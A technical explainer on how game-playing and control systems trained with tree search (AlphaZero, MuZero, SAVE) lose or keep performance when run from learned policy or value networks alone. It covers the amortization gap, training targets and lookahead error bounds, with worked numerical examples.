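# Running an AI system without the search it was trained with: what is lost when learned value estimates replace lookahead

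## Planning by search, and acting without it

Many AI systems that play games or control machines choose their actions by search. They simulate possible futures from the present situation, compare the outcomes, and take the action that leads to the best one. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this design back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and divides it into a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that gives each position a number. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had both. Such programs depended heavily on the search. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, their handwritten evaluations were reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending.

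That paper introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose neural network learns the evaluation from scratch. A network trained this way can be good enough to choose moves by itself, so engineers can train the system with search and then run only the network.

### States, rewards and values

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot stands at a junction in a corridor. If it goes left, it earns 1 point on that step and the task ends. If it goes right, it earns nothing for two steps, then 2 points on the third.

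The robot's current situation is the state, $s$. Going left or right is an action, $a$, and the points are the reward, $r$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, so a course of action is worth $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.6 reduces the value of going right to 0.72, which makes left the better choice.

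A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives a probability for each action in every state. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward under the policy. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected total from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. At the junction, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the action values are 1 for left and 1.62 for right. The junction has a value of 1.62 under a policy that always goes right, and 1.31 under one that flips a coin there.

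The robot's program can find the better action by simulating both corridors to the end and adding up the points, which is called explicit search, or lookahead. If someone has already worked out the two Q numbers, the program can instead pick the action with the larger one, without simulating anything. The two methods always agree when the numbers are exact. In chess or Go nobody has exact numbers, so a network estimates them. These estimates make up a learned value function, and they are sometimes wrong.

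### Monte Carlo tree search

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so a full tree holds about 810,000 positions at a depth of four moves and 729 million at a depth of six, and search has to be selective. Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat dates to 2006, samples promising lines of play and leaves others out. The most relevant version here is the one in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

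AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability $p$ for every move and a single number $v$, between −1 and +1, that forecasts the result for the player to move. The search uses this network to build a tree of positions. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, the tree stores the number of times the search has tried the move, $N(s,a)$; the sum of the values found beneath it, $W(s,a)$; their average, $Q(s,a) = W/N$; and the network's probability for the move, $P(s,a)$, known as the prior. Each simulation has four steps.

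1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score under the formula below, then does the same from the next position, until it arrives at one that the tree does not yet contain. This position is the leaf.
2. Expand. The program adds the leaf to the tree, with all its legal moves. Each starts with zero visits and with the network's probability as its prior.
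3. Evaluate. The same pass through the network yields $v$ for the leaf. This leaf value stands in for all the play that the search will not simulate.
4. Back up. The program returns along the path it took. For each move on the way it adds 1 to $N$, adds the leaf value to $W$ (counted from the side of the player who made the move) and recomputes the average $Q$.

The selection formula, a variant of a rule called PUCT, is

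$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far, $\sum_b N(s,b)$ is the total number of visits to moves from this position, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second part of the score is large for moves that the network rated highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks with each visit to the move.

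Suppose $c = 1$ and the priors are 0.7 for move A and 0.3 for move B. The search has tried A eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and B once, with a value of 0.4. A scores $0.5 + 0.7 \times 3/9 = 0.73$ and B scores $0.4 + 0.3 \times 3/2 = 0.85$, so the search tries B again although A has the better average. If this visit ends in a leaf worth −0.4, B's average drops to 0 and its score to 0.32, and the search goes back to A.

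When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it visited most often. In training, it sometimes picks a move at random, with probability proportional to visits, to add variety. Earlier versions of the method had no network to evaluate a leaf, so they played the game out from there with fast or random moves. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, so every value in its search comes from the network's estimates of positions, except where a game ends inside the tree.

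The select step also needs a way to determine which position follows each move. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the exact rules of the game for this. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learns a model that predicts the consequences of actions and uses that model to search.

### How search trains the network

AlphaZero begins with random weights and plays against itself. In every position it runs 800 simulations, turns the visit counts into a set of move probabilities $\pi$ (here a list of numbers from one search, and not a whole policy), and picks its move from them. At the end of the game the rules give a result $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The program stores each position together with the search probabilities and the result, and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

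$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference pushes the network's forecast $v$ toward the game's result. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ match those of the search. The last term keeps the weights small, and its constant $c$ is unrelated to the one in the selection formula. The updated network then guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats. For chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games on about 5,000 specialised processors.

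The cycle makes progress because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would pick unaided. The AlphaGo Zero paper therefore calls tree search a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes a policy and produces a better one. The network is trained to match the better policy, which makes the next search stronger and gives the network a new target. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a short account for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program as its own teacher.

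Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) arrived at the same algorithm independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. Their expert is a tree search, and their apprentice is a network that learns to imitate it. They tested the algorithm on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Search works out a strong plan for one position but, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, learns nothing that carries over to other positions. The network can apply what it has learned to other positions, but its output is approximate.

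Anthony and colleagues also measured how much the apprentice network improves the search. A search that used the network's move probabilities won 97% of its games against the same search without them, although consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

### Planning to learn and planning to act

Search therefore does several jobs in such a system. It computes the targets that the network trains toward. It chooses the actions during training, which determines the situations the network learns from. It also chooses the actions after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these jobs in MuZero, so they could switch each one on or off and compare the resulting agents.

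Once a system is in use, search serves only to choose its actions, so that is all operators give up when they "drop the search". An AlphaZero network that plays without search was still shaped by it, because the network learned to imitate the moves that hundreds of simulations recommended in each of millions of positions. By contrast, systems such as DQN, the Atari-playing network of the 2010s, had no lookahead in training either.

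### Four ways to run the finished system

After training, the same network can be used in quite different programs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, in three settings: with a search of 400 simulations, with the value output alone, and with the move probabilities alone. A search at full match length is a fourth setting.

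| Setting | What the program does for each move | Positions evaluated per chess move | Needs rules or a model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | Tree search for the whole time allowed | About 4.8 million (AlphaZero, one minute) | Yes |
| Small search budget | The same search, stopped early | 400 (Ruoss and colleagues) | Yes |
| Value network alone | Tries each legal move once and compares the resulting positions | About 30 | Yes, for one step |
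| Policy network alone | Takes the move with the highest probability | 1 | No, beyond a list of legal moves |

The first figure follows from the AlphaZero paper, which reports 80,000 positions per second and matches at one minute per move.

Choosing moves with a value network involves one step of lookahead on a strict reading, though people often count it as playing without search, as Ruoss and colleagues do. A value network rates positions rather than moves, so the program must use the rules to compute the position that each legal move leads to, have the network rate all of them, and pick the one that is worst for the opponent. A network trained to estimate Q avoids this step. It rates the current position and a candidate move together, so the program never has to compute where the move leads. The main models that Ruoss and colleagues trained work this way.

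Some systems combine search with acting without it. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built players for real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake in which the policy network keeps playing on its own while a tree search runs in the background. A small extra network sets how long the search may take at each decision point.

### Why operators drop the search

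The most obvious reason to act without search is that search takes time. In the games Muppidi and colleagues used, one pass through the policy network takes about two milliseconds, while 32 simulations take a whole 111-millisecond frame, and the ghosts in Pac-Man keep moving while the program searches. Planning also delays robots. *PlayPolicy* (2026), a system for dexterous manipulation, can plan by repeatedly comparing candidate actions inside a learned model of the world, which delays each action. To avoid this delay, it can instead run the planner inside the model beforehand, record the planner's choices, and train a policy to produce them directly.

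Search also takes computation, roughly one network pass per simulation, at every decision. Hamrick and colleagues found that search added little after training in most of their environments, with exceptions including Go, and suggested that leaving it out may be the prudent use of computing power. Leaving it out does not necessarily save computation, though. The largest chess network of Ruoss and colleagues has 270 million parameters and must rate every legal move, and they concede that it is too slow to do well in computer chess tournaments.

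Sometimes a system can't search because it has no model of its environment. AlphaZero's method requires a perfect simulator, which is available for board games but not for most real-world problems. A learned model can replace the simulator, but its errors compound the further ahead it predicts. A system trained in a simulator and then deployed outside it may have no usable model of its new surroundings.

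Dropping the search raises questions about performance and oversight. In the same state, the search and the network may choose different actions, so the performance question is how much worse the network's choices turn out, both on tasks like those in training and on tasks that have changed. Oversight may suffer because a tree search leaves a record of the moves it tried, how often it tried them and how it rated each, while a policy network leaves only a list of probabilities. An overseer, meaning the people or tools that check what a system is doing and why, can read the search record. But the record is less revealing than it looks, because its leaf values also come from a network. Someone who sees that the search preferred a line because its last position scored 0.7 and not 0.4 still has to find out what the network was scoring.

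## How the results of search are stored in a network

A tree search and a trained policy network both answer the question of what to do in a given state, but they do the work at different times. Let $J(s,a)$ be the expected outcome of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A search looks for the action

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a J(s,a)$$

and solves this problem afresh in every state it meets, estimating $J$ with simulations and leaf values. This is direct optimization. In amortized optimization the work comes earlier. Developers run a search in many states drawn from a training distribution $p$, record a target $y(s)$ in each, and fit a single set of weights that minimizes the average error:

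$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(s),\, y(s))\,\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(s)$ is the network's output and $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the target. At deployment the program only evaluates $f_{\theta^*}(s)$, though it may then take an argmax over the outputs the network has already computed.

### Millidge's distinction and its critics

In his blog post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, Beren Millidge explained the two terms to an AI safety audience because he expected the two kinds of system to need different safety work. He points out that a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time to play arbitrarily well, while an amortized player has to see millions of games. With infinite computing power, he writes, the direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, and the amortized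 optimizer would find the best estimate of a solution given its training data. If the data contain no good solutions to some kind of problem, more computation will not help the amortized optimizer find them.

Readers criticized the post's mathematics in the comments. The original formulas maximized a loss that they should have minimized, an error that is no longer in the version on the forum LessWrong. Millidge also took his formula for direct optimization from statistics, where the task is to fit a simple probability distribution to the unknown causes of some data. One commenter noted that the formula compared the fitted distribution with the joint distribution of causes and data instead of the distribution of causes given the data. For a fixed data point, the two comparisons differ only by a constant, so both give the same best fit. The commenter's more important objection was that a tree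 search adjusts no parameters and is better described by a plain argmax over actions. The formulas above follow that suggestion.

A separate objection to the infinite-compute contrast was that developers could use the extra computing power to make more training data. With search results from every possible state, the amortized system would give the same answers as the direct one. That seems right, so the contrast holds only for a fixed dataset. Another reader argued that we learn little about what a network computes from knowing that it was fitted to data, since it might carry out something like a search internally.

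The comments also give an example from language models. A program can generate many answers, score them with a network trained to rate answers, and return the best one. Developers can instead train the language model against the same scores, so that a single answer is usually good. The second method does the work of selection during training rather than each time the model is used.

### Amortized inference

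To amortize a cost is to spread it over time. Researchers first applied the word to inference, the task of working out probable causes from observations. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do extra computation at the start so that they can answer a wide range of queries quickly later. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, brought the idea to psychology. They observed that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They thought human reasoning was unlikely to be so wasteful.

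*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) extended the idea to any family of related optimization problems, with policy networks as one case. In one of its examples, an image model takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems with a trained network, and about 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality from scratch.

Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which map a problem directly to an answer without evaluating the objective, from semi-amortized models, which do evaluate it, usually to improve a first guess over several steps. A policy network on its own is fully amortized. A short search guided by the network resembles a semi-amortized model because it evaluates possible outcomes again at decision time.

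### What a network can copy from a search

A finished search contains several things that a network could learn to reproduce.

| Target | What the network learns to output | What the target leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | The move the search chose | How close the other moves came |
| Visit counts | Each move's share of the visits | Why a move got its share, and whether the position is good or bad |
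| State value | One number for the position | Which move earns that value |
| Action values | One number for every move | The continuations behind each number, and how many simulations support it |

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on every target in this list except visit counts, with labels from Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. Their largest dataset has about 530 million state values and as many best moves, but 15.3 billion action values, because every legal move in a position has its own. Value labels also omit information. They gave the same value, 100%, to every position in which Stockfish had found a forced checkmate, so the label does not distinguish a mate in two from a mate in ten.

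A short search leaves many moves unvisited, and a common way to turn its action values into a policy is to fill in estimates for those moves. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that the resulting policy can put a lot of probability on moves the search never tried, which is dangerous wherever one bad move ends the game.

### From 100 visits to a training target

Suppose a search makes 100 visits from some position and splits them 60, 30 and 10 between moves A, B and C. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula for turning such counts into a target:

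$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target favours the leading move. At $\tau = 1$ the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$ it becomes 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it approaches the best-move target, with all the probability on A.

If $\tau = 1$ and the network currently gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, its loss, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$, is 1.09. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, which the network reaches when its probabilities equal the target. A training step raises the network's raw score for A and lowers those for B and C, in proportion to the differences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 between the target and the network's probabilities.

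Two networks might both give A the correct probability of 0.6, while one correctly gives B 0.3 and C 0.1 and the other reverses them. A best-move target assigns both networks a loss of 0.51, because that loss depends only on the probability of A. The visit-count target assigns them 0.90 and 1.12, so the network also learns which runner-up the search visited more. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets in Hex. The networks failed to predict the search's move about equally often, 47.0% of the time with best-move targets and 47.7% with visit counts, but the one trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 Elo, give or take 13. (Elo is a rating scale for players, on which a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%.) The researchers attribute this to visit counts penalizing a network less for confusing two nearly equal moves than for confusing a good move with a bad one.

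The target still omits most of what the search found. AlphaGo Zero always visits the move that scores highest under its selection formula, so after many visits the scores of the competing moves end up roughly level. Suppose they level off at 0.3, with the exploration constant at 1. C's target of 0.1 could then belong to a decent move or a blunder. If the network had given C a prior of 0.1, its 10 visits imply an average value of about 0.21, which makes C a decent move that the search barely explored. If the prior was 0.7, the same 10 visits imply an average of about −0.34, which makes C a blunder that looked attractive until the search found the reply that refutes it.

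Training discards the search tree, including the refutation and the play that follows it. Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per move and summarized the resulting plan in well under one kilobyte. The search's forecasts are also lost, so a split of 60, 30 and 10 may describe a position where A wins easily or one where A merely loses most slowly. AlphaZero compensates by training its value output on the result of the game. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) instead builds its value targets from the search's own estimate of each position, which preserves the forecast for the position but not the separate forecasts for each move.

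A robotics experiment suggests that the discarded parts of a search are useful for training. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) describes a system that plans how to move several objects and uses a policy network to guide further searches. Those searches succeeded 32.3% of the time when the network was trained only on successful plans, and 52.8% of the time when it was trained on every feasible step in the tree, including steps from promising plans that were never completed.

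Even a perfect copy of the visit counts is not ideal for a network that plays without search, because search evaluates each move as if more search will follow. A sacrifice may be correct only for a player who can find the next five moves, and a network without search may do better with a safer move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, therefore used self-play without search to further train a Leela Chess Zero network that had learned from visit counts. When the original network failed a chess puzzle, the winning move was its second choice in 71% of cases, and the extra training could often make that move its first choice. The training recovered none of the solutions whose probability had fallen below about 0.05.

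### The amortization gap

In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured the loss from amortization, which they called the amortization gap, a term now used in other fields. They studied image models in which an encoder network infers the hidden variables behind a picture in one pass, and compared its answers with those found by optimizing the variables separately for each picture. The encoder's answers were worse by 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability) on handwritten digits, 4.22 on pictures of clothing and 37.47 on small photographs. The pictures came from the training set, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the gap.

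For a system that acts, the corresponding quantity is

$$\text{gap}(s) = J(s, a_{\text{search}}) - J(s, a_{\text{net}})$$

where $a_{\text{search}}$ is the action that a search at deployment would choose in state $s$ and $a_{\text{net}}$ is the network's choice. If the best move wins 70% of the time, the search's move 68% and the network's move 60%, the gap is 8 points. The other 2 points are the search's own error. The gap can also vanish or turn negative, because a network that learns from many noisy searches can average out some of their mistakes. The strongest imitation network in the Hex experiments won 87 of 162 games against the search that had taught it.

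The gap is hard to measure because nobody knows $J$ exactly. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) estimates it on simulated control tasks by starting from the network's policy, improving it by gradient ascent on the objective, and recording how much the estimate of $J$ rises. Policy networks that refined their output over several steps had smaller gaps on average than those that produced it in one. But the estimates of $J$ came from learned Q-networks, which may be biased, so some of the measured gap could be estimation error.

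The gap has four sources: an imperfect search during training, limited network capacity, limited data, and states unlike those in training.

**Imperfect search.** Developers need millions of targets, so they use quicker searches in training than they would in a match. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts with 300 visits per move and works up to 800. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed mathematically what short searches do to the targets. The visit shares approximate the distribution $y$ that maximizes

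$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, y)$$

where the second term is a penalty for departing from the network's prior $\pi_\theta$. The weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of simulations, so after a short search the target stays close to what the network already believed likely. The approximation is also crude at first. If the ideal distribution held still during the search, then with 30 legal moves no share could be off by more than 3.5 percentage points after 800 simulations, but after 10 the limit is 72.5 points. Grill and colleagues add that a strong move discovered late needs many more visits before the counts reflect it, and that a move with no visits gets no improvement at all.

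**Limited capacity.** A network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of computation per answer, and some problems may need more. When Cremer and colleagues enlarged the encoder, the gap shrank from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing, so size was part of the problem, but most of the gap remained. In *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026), one-pass prediction also did clearly worse than step-by-step methods, even though convex problems are easy in that they have no false optima. Theory offers little guidance on how large a network has to be. According to *Memory-Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (2026), guarantees about the trade-off between stored solutions and fresh computation are still an open problem.

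The search labels only the states that developers run it on, and the network has to generalize to the rest. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity overfits its training examples and generalizes worse, so enlarging a network to reduce the error from limited capacity can increase the error from limited data.

The training positions come from games in which the search chose the moves. A network playing alone makes weaker moves and reaches positions that the search would have avoided. It has had less practice in these positions, so it makes more mistakes. Anthony and colleagues countered this by letting the network play, running the search in the positions it reached, and adding the results to the dataset. Adding three batches of 100,000 positions made their Hex network 120 Elo stronger. This also quadrupled the amount of data, so the experiment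 does not show how much of the gain came from using positions the network itself had reached.

### Why an average loss neglects rare states

A search uses all its computation on the current state, however unusual, while training divides the network's capacity among all states in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose that 999 positions in 1,000 are ordinary and one is a trap, where the natural-looking move loses. Training will make a change to the weights that lowers the loss by 0.001 in ordinary positions and raises it by 0.9 in traps, because $0.999 \times 0.001$ is slightly more than $0.001 \times 0.9$ and the average loss therefore falls.

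If traps occur at random and a player faces 60 positions in a game, about 6% of games contain at least one trap. A flaw that barely raises the average loss can therefore decide a noticeable share of games.

The loss also ignores how serious a mistake is. Amos notes that when a network learns by matching known solutions, two answers equally far from the solution incur the same loss even if one is nearly as good and the other is disastrous. Training on value targets reduces this problem, because the network then has to predict how good or bad each move is, but it doesn't help with rare cases. Gershman and Goodman recommend storing frequent inferences before rare ones when memory is limited. That policy suits a system that can compute the rare answers when it needs them, which a network without search cannot do.

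### SAVE: storing the values

Visit counts make especially poor targets when the search is short and most actions are bad. With ten simulations and thousands of possible actions, a search spends most of its visits on bad actions. A network trained on these counts then favours those actions, and the next search tries them again.

*Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) introduces SAVE, a method that trains a network on the search's estimate of each action's value instead of on how often the search tried it. The network's estimates then guide later searches, and the results of those searches are used to train the network further.

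1. The network supplies a value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for every action. The search treats this as the result of one visit that has already taken place.
2. The search runs its simulations and averages their returns with that starting value. If the network's value is 0.8 and two simulations return 0.1 and 0, the new estimate is $(0.8 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.3$.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and stores the whole list of estimates along with the reward it received.
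4. Training moves the network's values toward the stored estimates, and the next search starts from the improved values.

The training loss is $\beta_Q \mathcal{L}_Q + \beta_A \mathcal{L}_A$, where the $\beta$ terms are weights. $\mathcal{L}_Q$ is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which fits the network's values to the rewards the agent actually received. $\mathcal{L}_A$, the amortization loss, converts the search's values and the network's values into probabilities and penalizes the difference between them. Adding a constant to all the values doesn't change these probabilities, so the network learns how actions compare from search and the overall level of the values from real experience. Training the network to match the search's values directly worked less well, perhaps because ten simulations give noisy values but a more reliable ranking of actions.

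A test environment called Tightrope isolates the weakness of visit counts. It is a chain of 11 states, each with 100 actions, most of which end the episode. With small search budgets, an agent modelled on AlphaZero struggled to retain which actions were safe, while SAVE solved most versions of the task. With large budgets, both succeeded. In a harder set of tasks, agents stack blocks to reach a target or cover an obstacle, choosing from up to tens of thousands of actions. SAVE, trained with 10 simulations per step, did far better on these tasks than a pure search with 1,000.

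The block-stacking tasks also show that a network trained with search can keep errors that stay hidden while the search is running. In one variant, Hamrick and colleagues kept the search during training but removed the amortization loss. Whenever the network overrated an action, the search corrected the estimate and the agent chose a different action. Because the agent never tried the overrated action, the network never learned to lower its value. This agent's performance collapsed when the search was switched off.

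SAVE had a perfect model of its environment in all of these tests. Storing values also has a drawback, because a value, unlike a high visit count, does not show how many simulations it is based on. Hamrick and colleagues suggest training future networks to store both.

### Memorization and caching

Amortization differs from caching and memorization, two simpler ways of reusing work, because an amortized solver gives approximate answers in states it has never encountered. A cache stores answers already computed, so it is exact for the queries it contains and useless for any other. A network memorizes when it reproduces the answers to its training examples without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

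Chess openings make it hard to tell memorization from amortization. Many games begin with the same moves, so 14.7% of the boards in Ruoss and colleagues' main test set also occur in the training data. A good move on one of those boards fits either explanation. The remaining boards and nearly 99% of the starting positions in their puzzle set are not in the training data, so a table of past answers would not cover them. Even so, a new board may differ from a training example by only a single irrelevant pawn.

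Caching is a difficult case because stored answers can sometimes solve new problems. Gershman and Goodman asked 146 people to judge which officers in a military hierarchy had taken a bribe, given what others had done. One question contained a simpler one. When people saw the simpler question first, their answers to it predicted their answers to the larger one, with a modest correlation of 0.28. There was no such link when they saw it afterwards. People appear to have kept the earlier result and built on it. Gershman and Goodman count this as a simple form of amortized inference, although each stored piece works just like an entry in a cache. Unlike a policy network, which has only its single pass, a person still combines the pieces when the question arrives.

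## Why looking ahead corrects a faulty value estimate, and when it makes things worse

When a network plays without search, any error in its estimates can directly affect its choice of action. A search uses the same network only at the leaves of the search tree and computes the steps leading to them from the rules or a model. Depending on the task, this can reduce or magnify the effect of the network's errors.

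### One step of lookahead

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under the best possible policy and $\hat V(s)$ the network's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $e$. A program that acts greedily on these estimates looks one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next state, then takes the action with the highest total. For now, we assume it predicts that step perfectly.

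Call the program's choice $a$ and the best action $b$. They earn rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ and lead to states $s_a$ and $s_b$.

1. The program preferred $a$, so $r_a + \gamma \hat V(s_a) \ge r_b + \gamma \hat V(s_b)$.
2. At worst, the network overrates $s_a$ by $e$ and underrates $s_b$ by $e$. Therefore $r_a + \gamma (V^*(s_a) + e) \ge r_b + \gamma (V^*(s_b) - e)$.
3. Rearranging gives $[r_b + \gamma V^*(s_b)] - [r_a + \gamma V^*(s_a)] \le 2\gamma e$. The left side is the cost of choosing $a$ once and playing perfectly afterwards.
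4. The program doesn't play perfectly afterwards. It can lose another $2\gamma e$ at every later step, discounted by the delay, so the total loss is at most

$$2\gamma e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, one decision loses at most 0.18 in value, and the whole course of action loses at most 1.80. Dimitri Bertsekas published a bound of this kind in 1987, and Singh and Yee tightened it slightly in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). They considered the bound important because it means that small errors in a value function cannot lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour.

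A program can lose the full 1.80. *Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2022) gives a two-state example in which the loss is $e/(1-\gamma)$, or 1.0 with these numbers, and changing the rewards raises it to 1.80. In the changed version, a program in state 1 can stay and receive nothing, or move to state 2 and receive a reward of 0.18. State 2 gives the same reward at every step forever. Both states have a true value of 1.8, but the network estimates 1.9 for state 1 and 1.7 for state 2. Staying scores $0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71$, and moving scores $0.18 + 0.9 \times 1.7 = 1.71$. If the program always breaks this tie by staying, it never receives any reward. The worst case requires errors in opposite directions and a mistake that repeats forever, so most programs lose much less.

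A network that estimates action values needs no lookahead, but the bound on its loss is slightly worse. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* use the same reasoning to show that if the action values are wrong by at most $e$, the loss is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, or 2.00 here.

### Several steps of lookahead

A program that looks $h$ steps ahead finds the sequence of $h$ actions with the highest total of rewards and discounted leaf value, takes the first action, and searches again from the next state. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this is equivalent to looking one step ahead with a better value estimate.

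The better estimate comes from an operation called a backup, which replaces a state's estimate with the highest total of reward and discounted next-state estimate that any action offers. If the old estimates are wrong by at most $e$, each total is wrong by at most $\gamma e$, and so is the highest of them. Searching $h$ steps ahead amounts to performing $h-1$ backups before the final comparison, which reduces the largest possible error to $\gamma^{h-1}e$. Putting this error into the one-step bound gives

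$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

| Steps of lookahead | Largest error after the backups | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.24 |

These figures again use $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$. The leaf value has less influence at greater depth because discounting reduces its share of the total, and exactly computed rewards make up the rest.

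The bound that Efroni and colleagues state is larger:

$$\frac{2\gamma^h e + \delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}$$

This bound covers a whole training process that adds a new error of up to $e$ to the values in every round, whereas the formula above applies to one fixed estimate. The term $\delta$ is the error from a search that fails to find the best line. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is 18 for one step, 2.88 for five and 1.07 for ten. The one-step figure matches an older bound for training without deeper lookahead, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) quotes. Efroni and colleagues also ran experiments in a small grid world, adding random errors of up to 0.3 to the values in each round. Deeper lookahead led to better final policies, as the formula predicts.

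### Games without discounting

In chess and Go, a win counts the same however long it takes, so $\gamma = 1$. The factor $\gamma^h$ then equals 1 at every depth and the denominator is zero, so the bound shows no benefit from looking further ahead. For one-step lookahead over $N$ decisions, *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) bounds the loss at $2Ne$. With $e = 0.1$ and a game of 40 moves, this bound is 8, which is larger than the difference of 2 between winning and losing.

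Deeper lookahead can still improve the guarantee if it changes how the values are learned. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) analyses tasks of fixed length $H$ in which training works backwards from the end in jumps of $h$ steps, adding an error of up to $e$ at each jump. The loss is at most $2(H/h)e$. For a 60-step task, this limit is $120e$ with one-step jumps and $12e$ with ten-step jumps, because longer jumps add error fewer times.

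With a fixed network, search helps in board games for reasons that the bound leaves out. The bound assumes an equal error $e$ everywhere, which is too pessimistic because the rules give the exact value of any finished game. A search that reaches checkmate therefore needs no estimate there. Even if the game goes on, a few moves can lead from a position where the network's estimate is poor to one where it is accurate.

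The following trap is two moves deep. All values are from your point of view.

```
Your move
├── A: take a pawn             network: +0.5
│   ├── reply 1: checkmate     rules:   -1.0
│   └── reply 2: retreat       network: +0.6
└── B: defend                  network: +0.1
    ├── reply 1: attack        network: +0.1
    └── reply 2: retreat       network: +0.2
```

A greedy player compares +0.5 for move A with +0.1 for move B, takes the pawn with move A and loses. A player who looks two moves ahead assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player. Move A is then worth −1.0 and move B +0.1, so this player defends with move B. Because one reply is enough to refute move A, the network's high rating of the other reply doesn't matter. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of the replies instead of taking the worst, but it visits the strongest reply more and more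 often, so the average for move A moves toward −1.0. If the checkmate came six moves later, a search four moves deep would miss it and could also choose move A.

### The action gap

A program can still choose the best action when its value estimates are wrong. At the robot's junction in the first section, going right is worth 1.62 and going left is worth 1. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, here 0.62. If the program underestimates going right by 0.30 and overestimates going left by 0.30, the estimates are 1.32 and 1.30, and the robot still goes right. If both errors are 0.32, it goes left. In general, the choice stays the same as long as every error is smaller than half the gap.

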